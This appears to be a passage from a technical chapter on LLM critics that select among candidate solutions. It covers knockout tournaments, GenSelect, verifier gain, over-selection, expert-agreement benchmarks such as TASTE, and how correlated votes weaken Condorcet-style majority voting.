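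Majority voting therefore returned 1. The critic, which was the same model, judged each solution separately many times. It judged the solution that reached 601 favourably 98% of the time, and no solution that reached 1 more than 36% of the time. A solver who finds only the triple (100, 100, 100) will wrongly answer 1, because (0, 100, 200) also satisfies both equations. On the full 15-problem exam, majority voting over 200 solutions from this 2024 model got 4 problems right, and the critic's choice got 8.

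#### Asking the critic for the most consistent answer

A vote prompt can also ask for the majority's choice. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023) describes *universal self-consistency*, in which the critic reads all the candidates and picks the one most consistent with the rest, without having to decide which is correct. On the shirt problem, a critic that followed this instruction perfectly would return $96, the same as answer majority.

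The method is meant for tasks where a program can't count answers. On a benchmark of open-ended questions with common misconceptions, 67.7% of the answers it chose from Google's PaLM 2-L were truthful, compared with 62.1% for greedy decoding. On maths it was almost as accurate as counting answers, scoring 90.2% against 90.4% on school word problems and 37.4% against 37.9% on harder competition problems. On a database-query task it matched a vote based on running the code, without running any code itself.

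The method's accuracy on the school problems fell when it had 16 candidates instead of 8. Chen and colleagues suggest that the longer prompt and the model's weak counting caused the drop. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (Oh and Lee, 2025) also reports that the method loses accuracy on tasks with short answers. When the answers are numbers, there is little reason to use a critic to find the most common one, because a program can count matching strings without counting errors.

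The wording of the request also matters. When Chen and colleagues asked for the most detailed summary of a long report rather than the most consistent one, the chosen summaries overlapped more with those written by experts. Asking for detail suits summaries, but in maths the most detailed solution can be a long wrong one.

### Pairs and knockout tournaments

In a pairwise comparison, the critic reads two candidates and says which is better. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, also allow it to have no preference, because both candidates may be right or both wrong, and forcing a choice then adds noise. Their verdict for candidates $i$ and $j$ is

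$$\mathrm{Pref}(i, j) \in \{i,\ j,\ \varnothing\}$$

where $\varnothing$ means no preference. Several critics judge each pair, each looking at one aspect, such as logic or domain knowledge. The candidate with more votes wins the match, and abstentions count for neither side, so 2 to 1 with two abstentions is a win. If the votes are level, the program picks at random.

A *knockout tournament* turns these verdicts into one choice:

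1. Put the candidates into pairs at random. If one is left over, it goes through to the next round without a match.
2. Ask the critic to compare each pair.
3. Drop the losers.
4. Repeat with the winners until one candidate remains.

Each match removes one candidate, so $n$ candidates need $n - 1$ matches. For 64 candidates, the rounds have 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 matches, which makes 63 comparisons in six rounds. Matches in the same round can run at the same time, but the rounds must run in order.

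The critic can also compare more than two candidates at once. With groups of sixteen, 64 candidates make four groups, and a fifth comparison chooses among the four winners, so the search takes five comparisons in two rounds. In general, each comparison of $g$ candidates removes $g - 1$ of them, so reducing $n$ candidates to one takes $(n - 1)/(g - 1)$ comparisons, rounded up.

| Procedure for 64 candidates | Calls to the critic | Rounds | Solutions the critic reads, with repeats |
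|---|---|---|---|
| Score each alone | 64 | 1 | 64 |
| Compare every pair | 2,016 | 1 | 4,032 |
| Knockout in pairs | 63 | 6 | 126 |
| Knockout in groups of sixteen | 5 | 2 | 68 |

The savings in the last row are larger than the reading alone suggests, because a reasoning model writes a long analysis before every verdict.

#### How a knockout uses the critic's accuracy

Suppose each candidate is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the critic picks the right candidate in a mixed pair with probability $a$. A match between two right candidates always produces a right winner, a match between two wrong ones never does, and the critic matters only in the mixed pairs. After one round, the chance that a surviving candidate is right is

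$$p' = p^2 + 2p(1-p)\,a = p + p(1-p)(2a - 1)$$

With $p$ = 0.3 and $a$ = 0.8, the chance rises to 43% after one round, 57% after two and 72% after three, the number of rounds needed for eight candidates. If the critic is right less than half the time, because the common mistake is more convincing than the truth, then $2a - 1$ is negative and every round lowers the chance.

If only one candidate is right, it is more likely to be eliminated. In a field of 64 it has to win six matches in a row, and at 90% each its chance is $0.9^6$, or 53%. If the program instead keeps the best candidate so far and matches it against each newcomer in turn, a right candidate near the front of the queue has to win dozens of matches. If its position is random, its chance of winning overall is only about 14%. *Random Knockout Tournaments* (2016) proves for one special case that playing a single match per round is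 the worst format for the strongest entrant, and conjectures that this holds generally.

Comparing every pair tolerates mistakes better, since one bad verdict takes away a single win instead of eliminating the candidate. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) proves that if the critic correctly judges every pair of one right and one wrong candidate, the candidate with the most wins must be right. In the shirt problem, each of the three right candidates beats all seven wrong ones, so it has at least seven wins, while a wrong candidate can have at most six. This holds however the critic judges pairs of two right or two wrong candidates.

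A knockout gives the same guarantee under the same assumption, because only another right candidate can eliminate a right one. For ten candidates, it needs 9 comparisons, while comparing every pair needs 45. The extra comparisons are useful only if the critic makes mistakes.

*Joint Consistency* (2026) lists three other ways to combine the results of many pairwise comparisons. Copeland's method ranks candidates by wins and losses. Elo ratings, used in chess, go up or down after each match. The Bradley–Terry model assumes each candidate has a hidden strength and finds the values that best explain all the results. The paper also describes a knockout tournament that only matches candidates with different answers, which avoids using calls to compare identical answers.

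*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) uses Elo ratings when a task needs a rating for every candidate and a knockout tournament when it needs only the best one. In both cases, it samples several verdicts per pair. In *Knockout LLM Assessment* (2025), the critic reads two answers together and scores each one, and an answer's final score is its average across all its matches.

### GenSelect

The closest modern counterpart to the vote prompt of Tree of Thoughts is *GenSelect*, in which a reasoning model reads up to 16 complete solutions and picks the best. Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) tested it on 256 problems from AIME and the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). An open reasoning model, QwQ-32B, wrote 64 solutions to each problem and also acted as the critic. The critic saw only summaries of the solutions, because early experiments showed no significant benefit from including the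 full reasoning.

The critic's instructions are to group the solutions by final answer, explain the contradictions between them, remove solutions with clear errors and compare the rest. The program ran a knockout with groups of sixteen, then a final between the four winners.

| How the program chose among 64 solutions | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Trained reward model | 66.8% |
| Answer majority | 68.4% |
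| QwQ-32B scoring each solution alone | 69.1% |
| GenSelect, one run of the knockout | 72.1% |
| GenSelect, eight runs and a vote among the results | 73.4% |
| Ceiling (at least one of the 64 is right) | 85.2% |

Although the reward model had 72 billion parameters to the critic's 32 billion, it did worse than counting answers. Toshniwal and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between its training data and QwQ's solutions.

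Answer majority solved about 43 fewer problems than the ceiling, and eight runs of GenSelect solved 13 more than answer majority. A single run solved about eight more of the 256 problems than scoring alone. The gap is modest, but the same model judged the same solutions both ways, so it is fairly good evidence in favor of comparing solutions.

Group size made almost no difference. A single run scored 72.1% with groups of two, 72.6% with four, 72.3% with eight and 72.1% with sixteen. So 63 comparisons in pairs did no better than five in groups of sixteen, and eight runs with groups of sixteen take 40 calls, fewer than one run in pairs.

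#### More candidates or more votes

Running a critic uses compute that could instead generate more solutions. Toshniwal and colleagues therefore compared two ways of using $2n$ generations. They either sampled $2n$ solutions and took the majority answer, or sampled $n$ solutions and ran the selection prompt $n$ times.

| Model | $n$ | $2n$ solutions, answer majority | $n$ solutions, $n$ selections |
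|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 4 | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 8 | 84.4% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 16 | 84.4% | 87.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 4 | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 8 | 66.8% | 69.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 16 | 68.0% | 71.9% |

For QwQ, the weaker model, selection was better at every size. For DeepSeek-R1, the two methods differed by only one problem at $n$ = 4, and selection pulled ahead from $n$ = 8. The majority score for DeepSeek-R1 stayed at 84.4% when the number of solutions doubled from 16 to 32, so by then extra samples mostly repeated answers it already had.

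The budgets are equal only in the number of generations. A selection may use more or fewer tokens than a solution. The second method also probably takes longer, because selection can't start until the solutions are finished.

#### Selection in a competition

*AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues, 2025) describes work that some of the same researchers had done a few months earlier for the second progress prize of the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for models on unpublished problems at national-olympiad level. They generated 566,000 examples of selections to train models to choose among solutions, and found that comparing solutions worked significantly better than judging each in isolation. They left selection out of their winning entry, which solved 34 of 50 problems, because of the contest's time limits.

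In their own tests, selection became unstable beyond 32 candidates, when the solutions no longer fitted into one prompt. The program then showed the critic eight random groups of 16 solutions and took the most common answer among its eight choices. If only one of 64 solutions is right, each group has a one-in-four chance of containing it, so on average the critic sees it in only two of the eight groups. This may explain part of the instability. The later GenSelect knockout avoids the problem because every solution appears in a first-round group.

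The contest work also reduced the compute needed for selection. The critic's analysis could be as long as an original solution, so Moshkov and colleagues trained models to write a comparison of at most 2,048 tokens instead. In early experiments, the shorter comparisons lowered accuracy by 1–2%.

### Training a small critic to choose

GenSelect relied on large reasoning models, and small ones are poor at the task without training. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, to select solutions. They gave it between 2 and 16 solutions to a problem and rewarded it for naming a correct one. In each set, at least one solution and at most half were correct.

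The table shows the accuracy of choosing among eight solutions by an untrained Qwen3-1.7B. The last column is for a programming benchmark, where the answers are programs, so the researchers could not take a majority vote.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution, no choice | 45.4% | 37.9% | 25.0% | 33.5% |
| Answer majority | 63.3% | 52.6% | 25.0% | n/a |
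| Untrained 1.7B critic | 48.8% | 38.3% | 26.7% | 34.7% |
| 1.7B critic trained on maths | 65.0% | 54.2% | 36.3% | 36.5% |
| 1.7B critic trained on code | 57.1% | 44.6% | 26.3% | 36.8% |
| Untrained 8B critic | 65.8% | 55.4% | 38.8% | 41.2% |
| Ceiling | 70.0% | 60.0% | 53.3% | 45.6% |

The untrained small critic did far worse than choosing the majority answer on both AIME sets. Reading the reasoning helps a critic only if it can follow it. After training on maths, the same model came close to matching a critic almost five times its size. The trained critic beat the majority answer by about half a problem out of 30 on each year's AIME, and by a large margin on HMMT, where the majority answer did no better than a single sample.

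The critic's skill carried over to better actors. When Qwen3-8B wrote the solutions, the small trained critic scored 56.3% on HMMT, compared with 50.0% for majority voting and a ceiling of 56.7%. The gains on code stayed small. Toshniwal and colleagues point out that unit tests sometimes pass a faulty program or fail a good one, which made the training signal noisier, and that judging a program takes a wider range of knowledge.

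### When comparing is easier

Models often overlook an error when they read through a solution, but can recognise it when shown where it is. Zhao and colleagues argue that comparing the solution with a second one shows models where to look, because a mistake is likely where the two disagree.

In an example from Guan and Du, the task is to count the ways to arrange the numbers 1 to 7 around a circle so that no two neighbours have a product above 20, with rotations counted as different. Two solutions both find that 7 must sit between 1 and 2, and that the other numbers then have four possible orders. One solution fixes the position of 7 and gets 8. The other allows 7 in any of the seven positions and gets 56, which is correct. A critic that reads only the first solution may overlook rotations, since each step looks reasonable. A critic that reads both only has to decide whether to multiply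 by 7, which the problem statement settles. Four of five critics preferred the correct solution, and the fifth had no preference.

Comparison also avoids the need for a fixed standard. A critic that scores essays one at a time has to decide what a 7 means and apply it consistently across calls, whereas a critic that sees two essays only has to decide which is better. This should reduce ties, and it did in Landesberg's test on 7,000 pairs of answers. GPT-5 tied 59.8% of the pairs when it scored each answer separately and 3.9% when it compared them directly. Its share of the possible improvement over random choice rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. When separate scores tied but the reference ratings favoured one answer, direct comparison almost always produced a winner, and 78.5% of those choices were right.

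Those results come from choices between two answers. Landesberg found the reverse with four answers per prompt and every pair compared. GPT-4.1-mini achieved 26.2% of the possible improvement by scoring and 12.3% by comparing, while GPT-5 achieved 79.8% and 68.6%. Comparing also used more than twice as many tokens. The tests covered only 100 prompts for the first model and 40 for the second, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the results are a good reason to test both methods on the task at hand before choosing pairwise comparison.

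Guan and Du's results favour comparing candidates. They tested three actors (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-8B) on five tasks in maths, general knowledge and chess, with eight candidates per problem. In 14 of the 15 combinations of actor and task, their tournament did better than a majority vote over answers, a reward model, and a method in which the critics approved or rejected each candidate separately. That last method used the same aspects as the tournament, so the tournament's advantage over it comes from comparing candidates.

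#### When all the candidates are wrong

Voting produces a winner even when every candidate is wrong, and the result looks the same as one from a set with a correct candidate. A knockout has the same flaw even when critics may abstain, because the program picks at random when they do, and a wrong candidate still wins. Toshniwal and colleagues trained their small critic only on sets that included a correct solution, so it had no chance to learn to recognize a set without one.

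A vote picks a winner even when every candidate is wrong. This does no extra harm when the vote chooses the final answer, but it does harm a tree search, which then uses more calls exploring a dead branch. Depth-first search needs the critic to reject candidates outright, so it can't run on votes alone. The critic can score the winner with a value prompt, which takes few extra calls, and the search can backtrack if the score is low.

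A set of candidates that all make the same mistake is nearly as bad, because comparing them exposes only their differences.

#### When there are too many to read together

In the GenSelect experiments, QwQ-32B could handle 40,960 tokens, including its own reasoning. Sixteen summaries of 2,048 tokens take up 32,768 tokens and leave 8,192 for the comparison. Thirty-two such summaries would not fit. Newer models accept much longer prompts, but they may still compare the candidates poorly even when all of them fit.

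Li and colleagues tested this with a small model that had to pick the right element on a web page, such as a button, from a list of candidates. They trained one version to read all the candidates together and others to score each one alone. With up to 16 candidates, the version that read them together was right on 18.8% of the steps, and the best of the others on 16.5%. With up to 64, the first fell to 7.3% and the second to 14.1%, even though the longer list contained the right element more often.

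The joint reader had 2 billion parameters and gave a single label without reasoning first, so a large reasoning model would probably lose less accuracy from reading candidates together. Still, dividing a big pool into groups of eight or sixteen takes only a few extra calls, and groups of that size did no worse than pairs on the GenSelect problems.

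## What one choice can gain, and how accurate the critic must be

However the program words its request, the critic can only choose among the candidates that the actor wrote. A program that samples a pool of candidates and returns one of them therefore solves a problem with probability

$$P(\text{solved}) = P(\text{pool has a right candidate}) \times P(\text{critic picks a right one} \mid \text{pool has one})$$

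In the GenSelect tests, 85.2% of the pools contained a correct solution, and eight runs of the critic picked one on 73.4% of the problems. So the critic picked a correct solution for 86% of the problems where the pool had one, compared with 80% for a majority vote over the answers. In a tree search, the critic affects both whether the pool contains a correct solution and whether one is picked, because the actor only extends the states that the critic has kept.

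### What the pool contains

*Pass@n* is the share of problems for which at least one of $n$ candidates is right. If every try succeeds with the same probability $p$, independently of the others, then all $n$ fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, so

$$\text{pass@}n = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

This is the calculation that predicted 98% for GPT-4's 100 chains of thought on Game of 24, where Yao and colleagues observed 49%.

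GPT-4's 4% accuracy per chain is an average over puzzles, and the formula treats it as the chance on each one. Suppose instead that GPT-4 had an 8% chance per chain on half of the puzzles and no chance on the rest. The average is still 4%, but pass@n behaves very differently:

| Tries | Every puzzle at 4% | Half at 8%, half at 0% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 10 | 34% | 28% |
| 100 | 98% | 50% |
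| 1,000 | 100% | 50% |

The real spread was surely more gradual than this, but the crude version lands within a point of the observed figure. For $M$ problems with different chances $p_i$, the correct formula averages over the problems:

$$\text{pass@}n = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[1 - (1-p_i)^n\right]$$

Each extra try adds less than the one before, so problems with a high chance of success can't make up for those with a low chance. Uneven chances therefore always make pass@n lower than the simple formula gives when $n$ is 2 or more. The error is small at ten tries but large at a hundred, so a developer who checks the formula on a few samples can easily misjudge pass@n for many.

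The actor with the higher average accuracy can be the worse choice when a critic selects among many samples. When GPT-4 answered directly, without intermediate steps, it was right 7.3% of the time, nearly twice as often as with a chain of thought. But its pass@100 was only 33%, 16 points lower than with a chain of thought, because its successes fell on fewer puzzles. On the puzzles that each prompt solved at least once, the direct prompt succeeded in about 22% of tries and the chain of thought in about 8%. The direct prompt is therefore the better choice without a critic, but the chain of thought is better with a sound checker and 100 samples.

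Pass@n also counts lucky guesses. Random guessing among four options has a 94% chance of hitting the right one at least once in ten tries ($1 - 0.75^{10}$). A high pass@n on a multiple-choice test may therefore mean very little, since a critic that reads the reasoning would find no reason to choose the lucky candidate.

### Verifier gain

In rejection sampling, the simplest way to use a critic, the actor writes candidates one at a time until the critic accepts one, which becomes the output. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measures what this can add by *verifier gain*, the share of accepted candidates that are right minus the actor's accuracy without a critic.

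Two error rates determine it. The *false positive rate* $f$ is how often the critic accepts a wrong candidate, and the *false negative rate* is how often it rejects a right one. Write $a$ for the share of right candidates that it accepts, which is 1 minus the false negative rate. If the actor is right with probability $p$, then

$$\text{gain} = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)f} - p$$

A critic that accepts every candidate, or accepts candidates at random, has a gain of zero because the accepted candidates are on average no better than the full set. The gain is positive only if $a$ is larger than $f$.

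Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, can't replace it. If the actor is right 5% of the time, a critic that rejects every candidate is 95% accurate but doesn't help choose among them.

#### When right plans are rare

Suppose an actor writes a right plan 5% of the time, and a critic accepts 80% of right plans and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 plans, 50 are right and 950 are wrong. The critic accepts 40 of the right ones and 95 of the wrong ones. It judges 895 of the 1,000 plans correctly, so it is about 90% accurate, but only 40 of the 135 plans it accepts are right, or about 30%.

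If the same critic judges 1,000 plans from an actor that is right 40% of the time, it accepts 320 of the 400 right plans and 60 of the 600 wrong ones, so 84% of the accepted plans are right. The critic's accuracy is slightly lower than before, at 86%.

| Actor is right | Critic's accuracy | Accepted plans that are right | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 7% | 6 points |
| 5% | 90% | 30% | 25 points |
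| 25% | 88% | 73% | 48 points |
| 40% | 86% | 84% | 44 points |
| 90% | 81% | 99% | 9 points |

The critic is the same in every row, and it helps most when the actor is right about a quarter of the time. A much better actor leaves little room for improvement, and a much worse one produces so many wrong plans that, with a 10% false positive rate, the wrong plans the critic accepts outnumber the right ones.

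#### How accurate is accurate enough

The arithmetic is easier in odds. An actor that is right 5% of the time has odds of 1 to 19. If the critic accepts its answer, these odds are multiplied by $a/f$, which here is 0.8/0.1 = 8. The new odds are 8 to 19, or about 30% again.

The ratio $a/f$ determines how much the critic can improve on the actor's accuracy. With the 5% actor, accepted plans are more likely right than wrong only if the ratio exceeds 19, and they are right 90% of the time only if it reaches 171. If the critic accepts 80% of right plans, a ratio of 171 means it can accept only about one in 214 wrong plans. With the 40% actor, 90% accuracy requires a ratio of only 13.5, which at the same 80% rate means accepting about one in 17 wrong plans.

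With a weak actor, reducing the critic's false positives therefore helps more than reducing its false negatives. If the critic in the example accepted every correct plan, the share of accepted plans that are correct would rise from 30% to 34%. If it halved its false positives instead, the share would rise to 46%.

A strict critic needs more candidates. Suppose it accepts 40% of right plans and 2% of wrong ones. The ratio of these rates rises to 20, and the share of accepted plans that are right rises to 51%, but the actor has to write about 26 plans for each one accepted, up from about 7.

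#### How Lu and colleagues checked the measure

The formula assumes the actor can keep trying forever. To test whether it predicts anything when tries are limited, Lu and colleagues took twelve open models, the three smallest from each of four families, and ran all 144 pairings of actor and critic on nine sets of problems. In each pairing, the actor wrote up to ten solutions, stopping when the critic accepted one. If the critic accepted none, the program kept the last.

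They then compared the measured improvement with the verifier gain for each pairing. The correlation was considerably stronger with ten tries than with three, because the critic may accept nothing in three tries. For example, it accepts only 13.5% of the 5% actor's plans, so there is a 65% chance that it accepts none of the first three. The program returns a right plan 11% of the time with three tries and 23% with ten. With more tries, this rate approaches the 30% that the formula gives.

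Estimating the gain takes only one round of verdicts on existing solutions, so it is a quick way to compare critics before building anything. Lu and colleagues used it mainly to compare critics from the actor's own model family with critics from other families. But a correlation shows only that the measure ranks pairings in roughly the right order, not that the predicted number of points is right.

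There is reason to expect this estimate to be too high. Suppose a test has two problems, an easy one that the actor gets right 90% of the time and a hard one that it gets right 10% of the time, and the critic accepts 80% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones on both. If all the accepted solutions are counted together, 89% of them are right, a gain of 39 points over the actor's average of 50%. But most of the accepted solutions are for the easy problem, and rejection sampling has to return one answer to each problem. It would be right 99% of the time on the easy problem and 47% on the hard one, which averages 73%, a gain of 23 points. The simple formula for pass@n is also too optimistic because problems differ in difficulty.

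### When more candidates make the choice worse

If a critic only accepts or rejects, and accepts right candidates more often than wrong ones, adding candidates never lowers the chance of returning a right one, which rises towards a limit. Best-of-n always picks the candidate with the highest score, so it risks picking a wrong candidate that gets a very high score in a large pool. *Over-selection* is the point at which this risk outweighs the benefit of a bigger pool.

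Suppose 40% of the actor's candidates are right, and the critic scores each of them 8 out of 10. Another 59% have errors that the critic detects, and score 5. The remaining 1% are wrong but persuasive, and score 9. Best-of-n returns a right candidate when the pool contains at least one right candidate and no persuasive wrong one, which has probability $0.99^n - 0.59^n$.

| Candidates | Pool has a right one | Best-of-n returns a right one |
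|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | 87% | 84% |
| 8 | 98% | 91% |
| 16 | nearly 100% | 85% |
| 64 | nearly 100% | 53% |
| 256 | nearly 100% | 8% |

Given one right and one wrong candidate, this critic prefers the right one 98% of the time. It would look excellent on almost any pairwise test, yet it nearly always fails with 256 candidates. The outcome with a large pool depends on which candidates get the top scores, and those scores are too rare to influence an average over pairs.

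Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues measured such a fall in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They trained a model to score solutions to school word problems and had it pick the best. Accuracy improved as the number of solutions per problem grew to 400, then declined, which they attributed to solutions that fool the scorer. That scorer was a GPT-3-generation model and wrote no analysis before giving a score. Reasoning critics may be harder to fool. In the GenSelect tests, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was still rising at sixteen candidates, though that is too few to tell us much about pools of hundreds.

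One remedy is to stop at a moderate $n$. Another, which Cobbe and colleagues also found to help, is to let several of the top-scoring solutions vote on the answer. In the example with 64 candidates, the program could return the most common answer among the five with the highest scores. The wrong answer would then win only if the pool held at least three beautifully argued candidates, which happens less than 3% of the time, so accuracy would rise from 53% to about 97%. Voting requires answers that a program can compare for equality. A sound checker removes the problem altogether.

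### Plans that no program can check

For a research plan or a business strategy, nobody can count the critic's false positives, because nobody knows which plans are right. The usual substitute is to measure how often the critic agrees with experts.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, did this for research proposals in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from AI systems. They started from 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that a test's designers had not thought of, and Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, wrote 135 proposals in response. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

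Before the discussions, researchers' preferences matched those of colleagues 53% of the time, which is about chance. After the discussions, they matched 68% of the time, counting only judgments in which the researcher reported strong confidence. The benchmark keeps only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored with strong confidence and at least two points apart. Because one proposal would otherwise have been in 40 of 166 pairs, the benchmark also limits how often a single proposal can appear, which leaves 92 pairs.

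Baig and colleagues estimate that experts agree with the resulting labels 77% of the time. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so the team drew a score for each proposal from the researchers who had not discussed it with the labeller, and compared the two. For the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

They then asked 19 models which proposal in each pair was better. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so almost every model's score was indistinguishable from guessing.

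Even the 60% may be partly luck, because it is the highest of 19 scores. If all 19 models had tossed coins independently, the best would have reached 60% about half the time. There is some evidence that Fable 5 did better than chance. Its score rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the maximum, and from 46% to 58% when it scored each proposal separately. No other model improved with effort in both settings.

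Taking the figures at face value, we can calculate how much a critic helps in a knockout among eight plans, of which 30% are good on average. If the critic picks the better plan in 60% of pairs that contain one good and one bad plan, the chance of ending up with a good plan rises from 30% to 43%. If it does so in 77% of those pairs, the chance rises to 68%.

#### Candidates for the same question

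Fable 5 did much better when the two proposals answered different questions, matching 69% of the labels on those 74 pairs. Its overall score of 60% implies that it matched only about a quarter of the labels on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, but these pairs are the closest match to a critic's work in a tree search, where all the candidates respond to one prompt.

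The models seem to have judged these pairs by a different standard. The researchers' instructions, which the models also saw, were to put little weight on how well a proposal answered the question. Yet this was the basis for 42% of the models' justifications for same-question pairs, compared with 5% for the others. Hiding the question raised their accuracy on the 18 pairs by 17 points. Some models also changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 points when the two proposals swapped places.

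The way the proposals were selected may have made them even harder to compare. Opus 4.6 wrote 80 proposals for each question, and a model narrowed them down through several rounds of best-of-n selection before any researcher saw them. This probably removed proposals with faults that a model could easily spot, which would leave the pairs that models find hardest to tell apart.

Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leaders on general benchmarks for AI agents, but both scored near chance on this test. Baig and colleagues still think future models could close the gap with human researchers, citing Fable 5's 69% on pairs from different questions.

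#### What agreement with experts measures

The labels record which proposal a researcher preferred. Nobody carried out the proposed research, so when a model's choice differs from the label, the model may be wrong or the researcher may have missed something.

Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that two researchers are equally good at spotting it and make independent mistakes. To agree 77% of the time, each has to be right on about 87% of the pairs ($0.87^2 + 0.13^2 \approx 0.77$). A perfect critic would then match the labels only about 87% of the time, and a critic that matches 60% of them would be right on about 64% of the pairs. On these assumptions, Fable 5 is much less accurate than the researchers, and imperfect labels explain only a little of the difference.

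It is doubtful that the ten researchers made independent mistakes, because they came from two organisations in one small field and probably share many beliefs. If they all wrongly expected some technique to work, they would agree with each other, and a model that correctly predicted it would fail would lose points.

Transcripts of the discussions suggest why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know of relevant earlier work. Careful reading can fix both problems. Another 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, which an experiment could settle. But 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and the chance of success differently, and those disagreements may have no right answer for a critic to find.

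The researchers also worked fast, with 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes of discussion for every fifteen proposals, or ten minutes per proposal. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that this was too little time for a considered opinion, and that Fable 5 had also used very few tokens and had no web search. The 60% and the 77% are best read as scores for quick judgments. Either might rise with more time, and the gap between them could widen or narrow.

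The task in *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is to judge whether the method in a research proposal is sound, which is closer to a value prompt than to a vote. The benchmark has 1,099 real proposals with labels based on reviewers' opinions. For 327 of them, experts also judged the proposal by itself.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) scores a model's judgment by the results of the experiments it designs. A model designs an experiment, a coding agent runs it and reports back, and the model decides what to try next. The coding agent is the same for every model, so differences in programming skill don't affect the score. The score is how much computing the model needs to match the best attempt by human experts on the same task. Across eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 did as well as if it had 2.3 times the experts' computing budget (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

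That is far better than any model did on *TASTE*, but the task is different. Opus 5.5 could see each experiment's result before planning the next and drop ideas that failed, whereas a critic voting among unexecuted plans gets no such feedback. When a plan takes few resources to try, briefly testing the two or three leading candidates may be a better use of the budget than having the critic judge the text again.

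## Whether more votes make the choice more reliable

In Tree of Thoughts, the critic voted five times on each set of plans and labelled each Game of 24 state three times, because a single judgment from a language model is unreliable. Asking again takes far less work than building a better critic. The argument for repeated voting goes back to a theorem about juries that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785.

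### Condorcet's argument

Suppose a critic has to choose between two plans, one of which is better.

1. Each vote is more likely to be right than wrong.
2. The votes are independent, so knowing that one vote is wrong tells you nothing about the others.
3. Therefore the majority is more likely to be right than a single vote, and it approaches certainty as the number of votes grows.

The exact version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it, also assumes that every vote has the same chance $p$ of being right. For an odd number of votes $n$, the majority is then right with probability

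$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If votes are independent and each is right 60% of the time, the majority of five votes is right about 68% of the time. This is the sum of the probabilities that exactly three (0.346), four (0.259) or five (0.078) votes are right. With twenty-five votes, the majority is right about 85% of the time. If the critic is right only 40% of the time, more votes make the choice less reliable, with accuracy falling to 32% for five votes and 15% for twenty-five.

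With more than two candidates, the right plan only has to be the critic's most frequent choice. If the critic picks the right plan 40% of the time and each of three wrong plans 20% of the time, the right plan will almost always win given enough votes, even though most single votes are wrong.

The mathematics is sound, so the argument is only as good as its premises, and language models often violate both.

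### What correlation does to the count

Votes are correlated if they tend to be wrong on the same choices. Let each vote have variance $\sigma^2$ and each pair of votes have correlation $r$. The average of $n$ votes then has variance $\sigma^2\,(1 + (n-1)r)/n$. An average of $m$ independent votes has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent votes that the $n$ correlated ones are worth:

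$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

If the correlation between votes is $r = 0.5$, five votes count as about 1.7 independent votes. As the number of votes $n$ grows, the effective number approaches $1/r$, so at this correlation it never exceeds 2.

| Correlation $r$ | 5 votes count as | 25 votes count as | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 25 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 7.4 | 10 |
| 0.39 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
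| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.95 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Repeated votes from one critic are near the bottom of this table. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) had models choose between two answers to each of 419 questions from LLMBar, an adversarial benchmark for judges. Votes from the same model had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 family and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax family. For the smallest Qwen3 model, accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, a total gain of about eight questions.

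The effective number describes how much an average varies, so it doesn't directly give how often a majority is right. Yang and colleagues calculate the majority's accuracy by assuming that the critic's chance of being right differs from question to question and follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose spread depends on $r$. For a critic that is right 60% of the time with $r$ = 0.5, their formula gives 61% with five votes and never more than 62% with additional votes. Condorcet's formula, which assumes independent votes, gives 68% with five. On LLMBar, Yang and colleagues' formula was typically within 0.8 points of the observed accuracy, while the formula for independent votes was typically off by 7.8.

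### Misleading questions

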